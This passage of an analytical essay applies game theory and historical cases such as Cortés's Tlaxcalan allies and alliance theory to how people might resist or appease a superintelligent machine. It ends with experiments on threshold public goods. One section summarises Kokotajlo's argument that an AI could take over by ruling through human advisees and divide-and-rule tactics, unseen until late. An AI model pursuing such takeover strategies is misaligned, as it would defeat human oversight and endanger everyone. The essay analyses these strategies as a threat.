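Klaatu told people what the robots required, but without a spokesman people have to guess, and their guesses conflict. Turchin describes the artist George Widener, who makes complex pictures out of numbers that he thinks only a future AI will be able to solve. Widener hopes the AI will then keep people alive for entertainment. Gawdat wants people to reject AI that its owners use for killing, surveillance or manipulation. Levandowski's church wanted to ease the handover of the planet from people to machines. One machine might admire a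 person for boycotting military AI, while another might list that person as an enemy.

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Hanson (2001) asked a similar question about how people should behave if they might be living in a simulation that their descendants run and can stop at any time. If the descendants like to reward virtue, people should lead praiseworthy lives. But Hanson suspected that most such simulations would exist for entertainment, in which case people should be dramatic, which might mean being funny, heroic, violent or sexy. They should also keep the famous people around them happy, because a descendant might be playing one of them. And they should care less about others in general, since many distant people might be crude fakes. An all-powerful audience therefore gives people a reason to be kind only if it wants to see kindness.

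In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) applies similar reasoning to the machines themselves. He suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences of a "cosmic host" of powerful beings, and that people may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* lists the assumptions behind this view, including that the beings have stable preferences that a superintelligence could discover. Ordinary people would presumably have to trust the superintelligence's findings.

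People might not remain ignorant of what the machines want. A machine that wanted compliance would have good reason to announce its wishes, and could do so in every language at once. Guessing is mainly a problem for people who try to earn the favour of machines that do not exist yet.

The assumption that machines could observe people's behaviour is easier to defend, because people now leave a record of much of what they do and write. Gawdat worries that this record is unfair, because the news concentrates on cruelty and people are ruder online than in person. If people learned that their records mattered, they would improve them, for instance by giving to charity on camera. A capable machine might then look for things they did when they thought nobody was watching, and might also examine their motives. Some motives are already on record, since about 60 people told a pollster that they are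 polite in case of an uprising. Insincerity would not always matter, though, because a meal is just as nourishing when the giver is afraid of a machine.

### How the reward changes what people do

The effect of a promise to spare those who comply would depend heavily on whom it covered, even if everyone believed it. Suppose a machine has power over ten people. Each values survival at 100, and complying lowers a person's payoff by 10 whether or not it saves them.

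If the machine judges each person separately, complying is worth 90 and refusing is worth nothing, so everyone complies without having to think about what the others will do. If the machine rewards obedience, the ten will cooperate with it and may ignore each other. They will help each other if it rewards that.

Now suppose that the machine spares all ten people if all ten comply, and otherwise spares nobody. This is a stag hunt, because your effort is wasted unless the other nine comply too. Complying is worthwhile only if the chance that they all comply is above 10 per cent. If each of them complies independently with a probability of 75 per cent, that chance is only 7.5 per cent, so complying is not worthwhile. At 80 per cent each, the chance is 13.4 per cent, and complying is worthwhile.

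People in this game have good reason to care how the others behave. If you can make sure that one waverer complies while the other eight each remain 80 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all nine comply rises from 13.4 to 16.8 per cent. That is worth 3.4 points to you, which you could use to help the waverer or to threaten him, whichever works better.

The rule is close to hopeless for humanity as a whole. When eight billion people decide independently, complying is worthwhile only if you expect no more than about 2.3 of them to refuse. Increasing the value of survival from 100 to 10,000 raises that limit only to about 6.9.

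A machine might be won over even if only a small share of people behaved well. Gawdat's two per cent would be 160 million people, but one person's behaviour would decide the result only if exactly 159,999,999 others had behaved well. Each person could therefore leave it to the others. Gawdat says that his own refusal to click on whatever Facebook and Instagram show him makes no difference to the bigger picture, because so few people do the same.

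People are tempted to free-ride even in the group of ten. Suppose eight compliant people are enough to save everyone. If each of the other nine complies with a probability of 80 per cent, your choice has a 30 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, so you do better by complying. If they are each 95 per cent reliable, that chance falls to about 6 per cent, and you do better by relying on the others to comply.

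Things get nastier if the machine has only five places and gives them to the most compliant. If all ten people make the ordinary effort of 10, each has an even chance of a place and can expect 40. Anyone who raises their effort to 11 is sure of a place and gets 89, so the others have to do more as well. Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their effort back. In the standard model, evenly matched players put in as much, on average, as the prizes are worth, so the ten would put in a total of 500 points of effort for five lives worth 500. The person in sixth place also gains as much by pulling down the person in fifth as by overtaking him. If the machine ranked people by their kindness, contestants would be very kind to outsiders but wouldn't help each other to be kind.

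A machine could also reward informers. Suppose the ten have a plan to disable it, which has a 60 per cent chance of saving them all but will fail if anyone talks. The machine offers to spare only the first person who reveals the plan. If everyone keeps quiet, each has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, but someone who talks while the others keep quiet is certain to survive. If everyone rushes to talk, each has a 10 per cent chance of being first and surviving, while anyone who kept quiet would have no chance. Each does better by talking whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Competition authorities make a similar offer to price-fixing cartels when they give immunity to the first firm that confesses.

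People who hope to please the machine cannot choose which of these rules it adopts. If it aims to prevent resistance, the obvious choice is to reward an informer, because that requires sparing only one person.

### Collective punishment in practice

Human rulers have often made a group answer for each of its members. Under the medieval English system of frankpledge, men belonged to groups of about ten. If a member faced a criminal charge and the others failed to bring him to court, the whole group paid a fine. The members knew each other, and the demand on them was limited. A runaway cost them only money, so the group survived its failures and could do better next time.

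Harsher versions have had mixed results. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), the political scientist Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled, largely at random, with similar villages that it had not. He found that the shelling reduced later insurgent attacks by 24 per cent. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011) found that American bombing in the Vietnam War instead shifted control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong. Neither case cleanly tests a rule that spares a group if it behaves, because villagers who obeyed could still be hit.

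The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn argued in 1990 that group penalties can have opposite effects because they give members a reason to control one another. Members may use that control either to enforce the ruler's demands or to organise against him.

In July 1943, the Gestapo ordered the Vilna ghetto to hand over Yitzhak Wittenberg, who commanded the ghetto's underground. Residents feared that the Germans would destroy the ghetto if it refused, and many of them helped enforce the order by turning on the fighters who were protecting him. Wittenberg gave himself up and died in custody, and the Germans emptied the ghetto that September anyway. The residents had cooperated to save each other, but this weakened the only group that was preparing to resist.

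### The version that survives

The view is most plausible if people can earn survival individually, rather than humanity having to earn it as a whole. The machine would have to judge each person by how they treat others and spare everyone who qualifies. It would also have to announce this rule, see enough of people's private conduct to apply it, and keep its word. People would probably cooperate more under such a machine, for much the same reason that they pay their taxes when the tax office is competent. But the threat of extinction would have little to do with this, since a large enough personal fine would have a similar effect.

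Such a machine would also need a reason to want people to get on with each other. If it cared about them, it is hard to see why it would consider exterminating them, and people who realised this would have less to fear. A machine that did not care about people might still want something they could provide only by working together. Klaatu's robots want people to confine their violence to Earth, which would take an agreement among all the governments able to attack another planet. A superintelligence might want to stop anyone from building a rival. No single country could guarantee that, so governments and companies would have to inspect and restrain each other to protect the machine.

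## The view that a stronger power divides people

A stronger power can often get what it wants more easily by dealing with some people and leaving others out than by telling all of humanity to keep the peace or be destroyed, as Klaatu does in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. It then needs to be stronger only than those opposing it at the time, not all its possible opponents combined. People who hold this view think a threatened group is easy to divide because its members differ in what they have to lose, what they want and whom they already hate. Some will leave the fighting to their neighbours, and others will join the winning side, perhaps gladly.

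### Balancing and bandwagoning

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether states balance against a rising power, by joining others to resist it, or bandwagon, by joining it. The political scientist Walt (1985) argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that a state that allies with the dominant power has to trust in "its continued benevolence", so it is safer to join states that are too weak to dominate their allies. He also argued that a newcomer has more influence on the weaker side.

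Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. He also argued that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its distance, its ability to attack and its apparent intentions as well as its power. This explains how the United States could gather an alliance much stronger than the Soviet Union's without frightening its own allies into changing sides. According to Wikisum's *Walt*, a summary of the book, he also thought that balancing states can rely on each other because each is defending itself. A strong state that wants a weak partner has to make a sacrifice to show that it will not turn on that partner later.

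Walt did expect some states to bandwagon, or side with the stronger power, when they were very weak, could find no allies, or were in a war that was nearly over. People facing a superintelligence might be in all three situations at once, so his theory gives some reason to expect them to surrender to it.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt had looked only at states under threat. Walt defined bandwagoning as giving in to danger, so he missed states that join the stronger side for gain. Italy declared war on France in 1940, when Germany had almost defeated the French, and Stalin joined the war against Japan in 1945. Schweller thinks both wanted spoils more than safety. A military build-up that alarms one country can attract another that hopes to share in the conquests.

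If a stronger power threatens all of humanity, evidence that it is dangerous should lead the frightened states Walt describes to cooperate, but it will do much less to change the mind of a general who expects an AI system to make him ruler of his country.

Most of what scholars knew about balancing came from modern Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected eight case studies from other places and times, including Assyria, the Greek cities that faced Persia, ancient India, and China before its unification. The outcome was repeatedly hegemony, in which one state controls the foreign policy of others. According to a reader's notes on the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), balancing played a role only about half the time. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on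 the subject and found strong evidence in them against the idea that balance is normal.

Hegemony does not prove that nobody resisted, since states may have balanced against the hegemon and lost, as Kaufman and colleagues point out. But when one European state came close to dominating the others, powers from outside the centre, notably Russia and the United States, helped to stop it. Humanity would have no such outside help if a superintelligence threatened everyone.

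Submitting to an empire usually left most people alive, so joining the winner was often a reasonable gamble. People have less to gain from joining a power that they know plans to exterminate them, which favours resistance.

### How a coalition comes apart

When an empire expands one neighbour at a time, stopping it early benefits every state it might reach later. But the states next to it are in the most immediate danger, so distant states can leave the fighting to them. Sending an army a long way is also expensive. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's coastal game, a breach anywhere flooded everyone at once, whereas a state that an empire will take ten years to reach can spend that time hoping another state will stop it. If several powers are growing, states may not know which one to stop.

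The empire can also offer separate deals. Suppose it faces five states, each with land worth 10. They keep all their land if all five fight, but if any state stays out, those that fight lose everything. The empire privately offers to let each state keep land worth 6 if it stays out.

A state that is sure the other four will refuse the deal will refuse it too, because fighting is then worth 10 and the deal is worth only 6. But if it thinks each of them is 85 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that all four will is only 52 per cent. Fighting is then worth 5.2, so the state accepts the deal, even though all five would be better off if they all refused.

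The empire can gain even more by winning over a single state. If it offers one state 12, that state gains by accepting, no matter how much it trusts the others. The empire then conquers the other four, gives 2 to its new partner and keeps 38. If all five had accepted the offer of 6, the empire would have gained only 20.

The same tactics work inside a state. The political scientist Victoria Hui, whose work Kaufman and colleagues draw on, argues that expanding powers can bribe a rival state's officials and set its factions against each other. Thucydides repeatedly mentions Greek cities that fell to treachery.

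Old quarrels make such deals more attractive, because a state may fear its neighbour more than it fears the empire. Niou and Zeigler (2019) give several examples in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*. In 1833, the Ottoman Empire allied with Russia, which it had already fought in ten wars, because it needed help against Egypt. In the 1980s, Saudi Arabia and its smaller neighbours paid for Saddam Hussein's war with Iran, although Iraq had claims on Gulf territory. Saddam invaded Kuwait, one of those neighbours, in 1990. Each choice made some sense at the time, but such choices can help a more dangerous power grow. A machine could make a similar offer to the United States against China, or to China against the United States.

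### Fear of an ally

Allies may also worry that they will end up fighting each other. In Niou and Zeigler's model, this fear can strengthen the alliance.

In a hypothetical example, three states each have 100 units of resources and decide how much to spend on fighting. A side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the winner takes whatever the losers have not spent. If all three fight each other, each spends about 67 and ends up with about 33 on average.

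Now suppose that two of the states form an alliance against the third. If they win, they divide its remaining resources in proportion to what each of them spent. Each ally's spending also protects the other, which creates a temptation to free-ride. Niou and Zeigler then add a chance that the alliance will break down, in which case all three states fight each other. Their equations give these results:

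| Chance of a breakdown | Each ally spends | Outsider spends | Chance that the outsider loses | Each ally can expect | Outsider can expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30 | 74 | 44% | 37.0 | 93 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 75 | 50% | 37.5 | 75 |
| 50% | 46 | 74 | 56% | 37.0 | 59 |
| 100% | 67 | 67 | 67% | 33.3 | 33 |

Allies who trust each other completely have twice the outsider's resources, but they lose more often than they win because each leaves some of the fighting to the other. When there is a one-in-four chance that the alliance will break down, each spends more because it may need the same soldiers against its partner. This extra spending offsets the free-riding, and together they spend 75, the same as a single government ruling both would spend.

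Each ally gains only half a unit in this example, though Niou and Zeigler describe the gain as considerable, and it disappears once the chance of a breakdown reaches 50 per cent. The outsider is affected much more, as its expected payoff falls from 93 to 75 when that chance rises from zero to 25 per cent.

Niou and Zeigler also use the model to examine whether a weak state should join a strong one. Suppose two states have 90 units each and the third has 120. A weak state does better by joining the other weak state, even if the chance that the partners will fight each other is 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if it joins the strong one. This is because the weak state has more to fear from a breakdown with a strong partner, which can therefore spend less and leave the weak state to make up the difference. Niou and Zeigler conclude that it is generally better to bandwagon with friends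 and balance with enemies. To show when a weak state should join the strong one, they set the chance of a breakdown at 5 per cent with the strong partner and 95 per cent with the weak one. By their own formula, however, the weak partner is still slightly better.

Evidence from civil wars is consistent with part of this view, because it suggests that rivals can unite against a common enemy and still remain rivals. Zeigler found in 2016 that about three quarters of rebel alliances were between groups that had fought each other before or had opposing ideologies, and that these alliances made a return to civil war more likely.

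But the model leaves out an important way for a stronger power to divide people, because neither ally can join the outsider when the alliance breaks down. Niou and Zeigler acknowledge that the outsider would have a reason to tempt one of the allies away. If it could, the allies' distrust of each other might help the outsider more than their extra spending hurt it.

The effect of fear between allies also depends on what they contribute. A state that fears its ally has a reason to recruit more soldiers, since they can fight either an enemy or a former ally. But if two countries were cooperating by not building a dangerous machine, fear of the other country would be a reason for each to show less restraint.

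### An enemy that cuts links

People who want to resist together need to stay in contact, and an enemy can attack their links instead of trying to win them over. Hoyer and De Jaegher found that such attacks can stabilise a network whose links take a lot of effort to maintain, but can break up a network whose links take little effort, or stop one from forming.

An example shows how both can happen. Suppose four people each gain 1 for every other person they can reach, directly or through someone else. Each link reduces the payoff of the two people it connects, and the enemy can cut one link.

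If a link costs each person 1.25, the four can protect themselves by forming a ring. Wherever the enemy cuts it, they are left in a line and can all still reach each other. Each gains 3 and pays 2.5. If one of them drops a link to save 1.25, the enemy can cut the line in the middle, and that person will reach only one other. All four therefore have a reason to keep their links. Without the enemy, the ring would have one link more than it needed, so somebody would drop it. The two people in the middle of the line would then drop their links to the people at the ends, because each of those links costs them 1.25 and brings them only 1, and the last link would be dropped for the same reason.

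Now suppose that each person has to give up only 0.5 to form a link. Without an enemy, any two people would form one, because each would gain 1 from it. With an enemy, the first pair to form a link would lose it immediately and get nothing for the 0.5 they each gave up. So nobody makes the first link, although a complete ring would leave each person with a gain of 2. An enemy that could not destroy an established resistance network might still prevent a new one from starting, so people who expect such an enemy have a reason to make their connections before it arrives.

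### The Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards

In April 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He wanted to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. By the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so at most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish. These figures come from AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

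Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. The two had been fighting for decades, and the Aztecs had cut off Tlaxcala's supplies of salt and cotton. When Cortés arrived, the Tlaxcalans fought him too, and allied with him only after they failed to defeat him.

In the summer of 1520, the Tlaxcalans had a chance to reconsider their alliance with the Spaniards. The Spaniards had taken the Aztec emperor hostage, but the people of the capital rose against them, and they had to fight their way out at night, with heavy losses. The survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala. According to Spanish accounts, Aztec envoys then offered the Tlaxcalans peace if they would turn against the Spaniards. One Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but other leaders overruled him.

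The Tlaxcalans knew the Aztecs well and had good reason to distrust a peace offer from them. They also knew that the Spaniards fought well but could lose. If the alliance won, Tlaxcala could expect to be rid of its worst enemy and share in the plunder, and its leaders later said Cortés had promised to exempt them from tribute. They had little way of knowing how many more Spaniards would cross the ocean, or what Spaniards had already done to the people of the Caribbean islands.

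Cortés knew the Caribbean, where he had lived for some 15 years. He knew very little about Mexico, but his allies could tell him about it. He had also sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba, who sent a force to arrest him, so he needed a victory to save himself.

Other cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, tried to remain neutral, or joined Cortés and later abandoned him. Meanwhile, smallpox killed huge numbers of both his allies and his enemies.

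The Tlaxcalans saw the Aztecs as the stronger power and joined a few hundred battered Spaniards to balance against them. By Walt's reasoning this was sensible, because the Spaniards looked too weak to dominate anyone. But the alliance helped destroy the state best able to resist Spain. The Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed with their native allies and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala lost its independence, though it received more privileges than most of its neighbours.

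Nobody can be certain what the Tlaxcalan leaders were thinking. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war. The Tlaxcalans also had a reason to exaggerate their early loyalty, because they later cited it when asking the Spanish Crown for favours.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

A stronger power can keep its rivals from uniting by making a separate deal with one of them, although rivals do sometimes unite. In August 1939, Stalin made a pact with Hitler, and the two divided Poland. The pact kept the Soviet Union out of the war against Hitler for almost two years. Schweller asks whether the Soviet Union was bandwagoning (siding with the stronger power) to divert an attack or leaving Britain and France to oppose Germany, and suggests that these may be the same thing.

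Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Within three weeks, Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to help each other and not to make a separate peace. Winston Churchill had opposed communism since the Russian Revolution, but he joked that if Hitler invaded hell, he would at least say something favourable about the devil.

The Soviet Union had nothing to gain from another deal with Hitler because he had just broken the last one and his forces were killing Soviet prisoners and civilians in enormous numbers. In 1520, the Spaniards had not yet broken their word to the Tlaxcalans, who also had an older enemy close by.

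Britain and the Soviet Union remained suspicious of each other, and the alliance barely outlasted the war. Stalin complained that his allies were slow to invade western Europe and were leaving his soldiers to do most of the fighting.

### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo's essay uses the conquest of Mexico and two other cases to argue that an AI system could take over the world while controlling only a tiny share of its resources. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war and an epidemic. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European troops. Both depended on local allies, as Cortés did in Mexico. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had been responding to a simplistic model of how a military takeover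 would work.

He suggests that the conflict might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots. The side with the advisers would win, but by then the advisers would be the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who did not. Such a takeover could happen without looking like an external threat until it was nearly over. Like the Tlaxcalans, people would be thinking about an enemy they already knew.

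Kokotajlo also notes that the conquistadors fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat the Spaniards who came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. So rivalry between AI systems might not save people from them.

Readers' main objection was that smallpox had killed much of the population of both American empires and left their governments in chaos, so the conquests may be weak evidence of what a small force can do to a healthy society. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, although Afonso was capturing ports rather than conquering an empire. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew this qualification after reading three books on the subject.

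He also argues that the conquistadors' technological lead was modest and much of their success came from diplomacy and experience. Steel armour, horses and guns may have mattered more than he thinks. If so, the American cases are better evidence about a machine with a large technological lead than about one only slightly ahead.

Another problem is that he chose successful conquests. He replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that he predicted a third case before he came across Afonso. This makes it less likely that he picked a few lucky exceptions, but three successes cannot show how often small forces fail.

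An AI system would also be in a different position from Cortés. It would start out on computers that people own and power, and they could test it before relying on it. The Tlaxcalans could not test the Spaniards beforehand or read about earlier conquests. But the Spaniards needed native labour after their victory, so they had a reason to keep their allies alive. A machine that could run its own mines and power stations would not have that reason.

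## Whether danger makes contributing worth its cost

Everyone in a threatened group may have a lot to lose and still have no selfish reason to help. If you value survival at 100 and contributing costs you 5, you gain by contributing only if it raises your chance of surviving by more than five percentage points. A worse danger increases the 100 but not the effect of your contribution, which depends on how people's efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods on this basis in 1983, and De Jaegher and Hoyer use his categories to explain why defenders face a different strategic problem against a storm than against an attacker.

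Efforts may add up, as they do against a storm in the coastal game. Suppose a town's flood defences will certainly hold if every household fills sandbags and certainly fail if none does. If the town has ten households, each one that helps raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, so they all help, but if it has 100, each raises the chance by only one point, so nobody helps.

In other cases, everyone's protection depends on the weakest effort, as when each household builds its own stretch of a ring of dykes. Building your stretch is worthwhile if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that everyone else will build theirs. If each neighbour has a 90 per cent chance of building, building yours is worthwhile with up to 28 neighbours.

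Sometimes one person's effort can save everyone, as when a single rocket could deflect an asteroid. If acting costs 5 and survival is worth 100, you gain by acting when there is more than a 5 per cent chance that nobody else will. If all members are equally likely to act, the group is in equilibrium when that chance is exactly 5 per cent. The chance that no one in the group acts is then 0.25 per cent for two people, 3.6 per cent for ten and almost 5 per cent for a huge group. If survival is worth 1,000 instead, the chance for a huge group falls to about half a per cent. So even a very large group is more likely to be saved when the danger is greater, although most of its members free-ride.

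Holding back from building a dangerous machine is like the ring of dykes, because one builder may be enough to cause the disaster. Building a machine that could protect everyone, if that is possible, would be like the rocket.

### Reaching a known target

Many experiments on preventable disasters follow a design that the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published in 2008. They gave each student in a group of six €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

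If the other five players have each given their fair share of €20, you keep €20 by doing the same. If you give nothing, the fund falls short, and you keep on average €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. So contributing clearly paid only at the highest risk, which is also where the groups did best. This supports the view that danger increases cooperation, but half of the groups still failed at that risk. Players also had a reason to give that was unrelated to the risk. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90 per cent version, a successful group's fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

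Milinski's players could not talk to each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game in Australia in which players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, once at the start and again halfway through. The pledges were not binding, yet nine out of ten groups reached the target. The penalty differed slightly from Milinski's. Players in groups that missed the target lost 90 per cent of their money for certain, but the average loss was the same in both games.

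Pledges can help even when a group starts out unequal. In an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and his colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three players give the maximum for three rounds while three others gave nothing. Without pledges, the players who had kept their money went on giving less. When they could make pledges, they signalled that they would make up the difference, the poorer players believed them, and many more groups avoided disaster.

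*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players could tell each other how they felt and how they thought things were going. This improved the results, even in culturally mixed groups. Determined free-riders ignored the messages, but players who already wanted to help became less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

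People facing a real danger seldom know exactly how much effort will avert it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and let each student buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150. The players made proposals and pledges before buying any chips.

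Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Twenty groups played with this uncertainty, and half of them also didn't know the size of the loss. Sixteen did nothing to reduce the chance of loss. The other four reduced it to between 80 and 93 per cent, but still lost when a spinning wheel set the number of chips needed.

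The chip prices explain the collapse. If the threshold is 150 and the group is on course to reach it exactly, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it, on top of the 5 cents that every chip pays. Doubt about the threshold therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip is worth €2 to the ten players together but only 20 cents to the player who pays €1 for it.

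Players who did not know the threshold proposed an average of 166 chips per group but contributed only 77, while those who knew it proposed 152 and contributed 151. The players who did not know the threshold were using their promises to get other people to contribute.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how uncertain the threshold for disaster can be before contributing stops being worthwhile. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to its buyer. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the 5-cent payment, so buying it is worthwhile if R is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. They tested ranges above and below this value.

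| Chips needed | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping disaster. In the 140–160 version, disaster struck every group. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which means they don't separately confirm those results.

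The formula gives some support to the idea that danger unites a group, because the uncertainty about the threshold that a group can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, buying would have been worthwhile even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, though Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this. But if the group and its task were both ten times as large, the range would be 1,000 chips wide, and each person would have to stand to lose €950 for buying to be worthwhile.

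People seem to cooperate only slightly less when they are unsure how bad a disaster would be, but they can cooperate much less when they are unsure how much caution would prevent it. The second kind of uncertainty applies to superintelligence, because nobody knows how much caution would make it safe.

### Later results

The collapse is less severe when people can see what others are doing and adjust. In one version of the Australian game, the target could be anything from $0 to $240. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 42 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when players knew the target was $120. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, which players played only once, the chance was almost zero with an uncertain target and 85 per cent with a known one.

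Part of this difference comes from the choice of ranges. The Australian range started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in the German game did not. But the Australians also cooperated more. Without knowing the target, they gave $101 per group, only 15 per cent less than groups that knew it, while uncertainty cut the German groups' purchases by about half.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a warning halfway through the game. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 had no clear effect. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions to $124 and the average chance of avoiding disaster to 61 per cent, compared with 42 per cent, but with only ten groups the improvement could have been luck. About another dollar from each player, on average, would have made these groups completely safe, but only two of the ten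 reached $132.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later and larger experiment, run online with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, and a group that missed its target lost 90 per cent of what it had left. When the target was 100 tokens, half the group's total, all 25 groups reached it. When the target could be anything from 50 to 150, groups gave about as much as they did with the fixed target, and 80 per cent of them reached 100. This contradicts the earlier finding that doubt about the target reduces contributions, though the range of possible targets was narrower than in the Australian game.

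Groups did worse when targets were harder. When groups knew that they needed 150 tokens, or three quarters of what they had, 64 per cent succeeded. When the target could be anything from 100 to 200, 28 per cent reached 150.

A simple calculation suggests why people can miss a hard target even when they know exactly what it is. Suppose you must give either your full share or nothing, and the group will fail without you. Giving nothing leaves you with 4 tokens. If your share is 20 tokens and you give it, you keep 20 if the group succeeds and 2 if it fails, so giving is worthwhile if the chance that the others will do their part is above one in nine. If your share is 30 tokens, you keep 10 if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails, so that chance must be above one in three.

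Cooperation therefore depends on how much people must give up to survive as well as how much they stand to lose. People should cooperate more against a threat they could avert by each giving up a tenth of their income than against an equally deadly one that required most of it.

### Why large groups find it harder

In De Jaegher and Hoyer's defence game, with a shared resource worth 3 and a defence that costs 2, a player facing an intelligent attacker needs a two-thirds chance that all the others will defend for defending to be worth the cost. If the others decide independently, each must be 95.6 per cent likely to defend when there are nine of them, and about 99.6 per cent likely when there are 100. Raising the resource's value a hundredfold, to 300, lowers the figure for 100 others only to about 95 per cent.

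Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a similar problem in the laboratory. Every player chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and the group's lowest choice helped determine everyone's pay. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same game with every payment 40 cents lower. In his version, each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

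Each extra level of effort costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if it raises the group's lowest choice. The extra level is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that everyone else will choose at least that level. A single partner need only be more than 50 per cent likely to do so, but with 15 others choosing independently, each must be more than 95 per cent likely.

Weber collected results from several experiments, which show the lowest choice in each group by the fifth round:

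| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

None of these players could gain by free-riding, because anyone who made less effort than the others reduced their own pay too. Doubt about the other players was enough to make the large groups fail, and playing more rounds did not help them recover.

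Yet Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten nearly always succeeded when they knew the threshold. Players had made pledges and could buy extra chips to cover for one another. They also stood to lose €15 if the group failed, while a fair share of 15 chips had a net cost of €5.25, so buying it was worthwhile if there was at least a 35 per cent chance that the others would buy theirs. About 98 per cent of players bought at least as much as they had pledged. If each of nine others is 98 per cent reliable, the chance that all nine will deliver is 83 per cent, well above the 35 per cent needed.

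That margin would disappear in a moderately larger group. If people were just as reliable and nobody covered for anyone else, the chance would fall below 35 per cent with 52 others. Even in groups of ten, two people out of 200 bought far less than they had pledged, and each caused their group to fail.

### What helps large groups

Weber notes that large groups find the weakest-link game difficult even when they can talk. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017) tested two kinds of leader in a version where effort cost a lot compared with what it could earn. Some leaders suggested a level of effort, and others made their own choice first. Both kinds raised effort somewhat in new groups, but not enough in groups that had already settled on low effort, because some members did not follow the leader.

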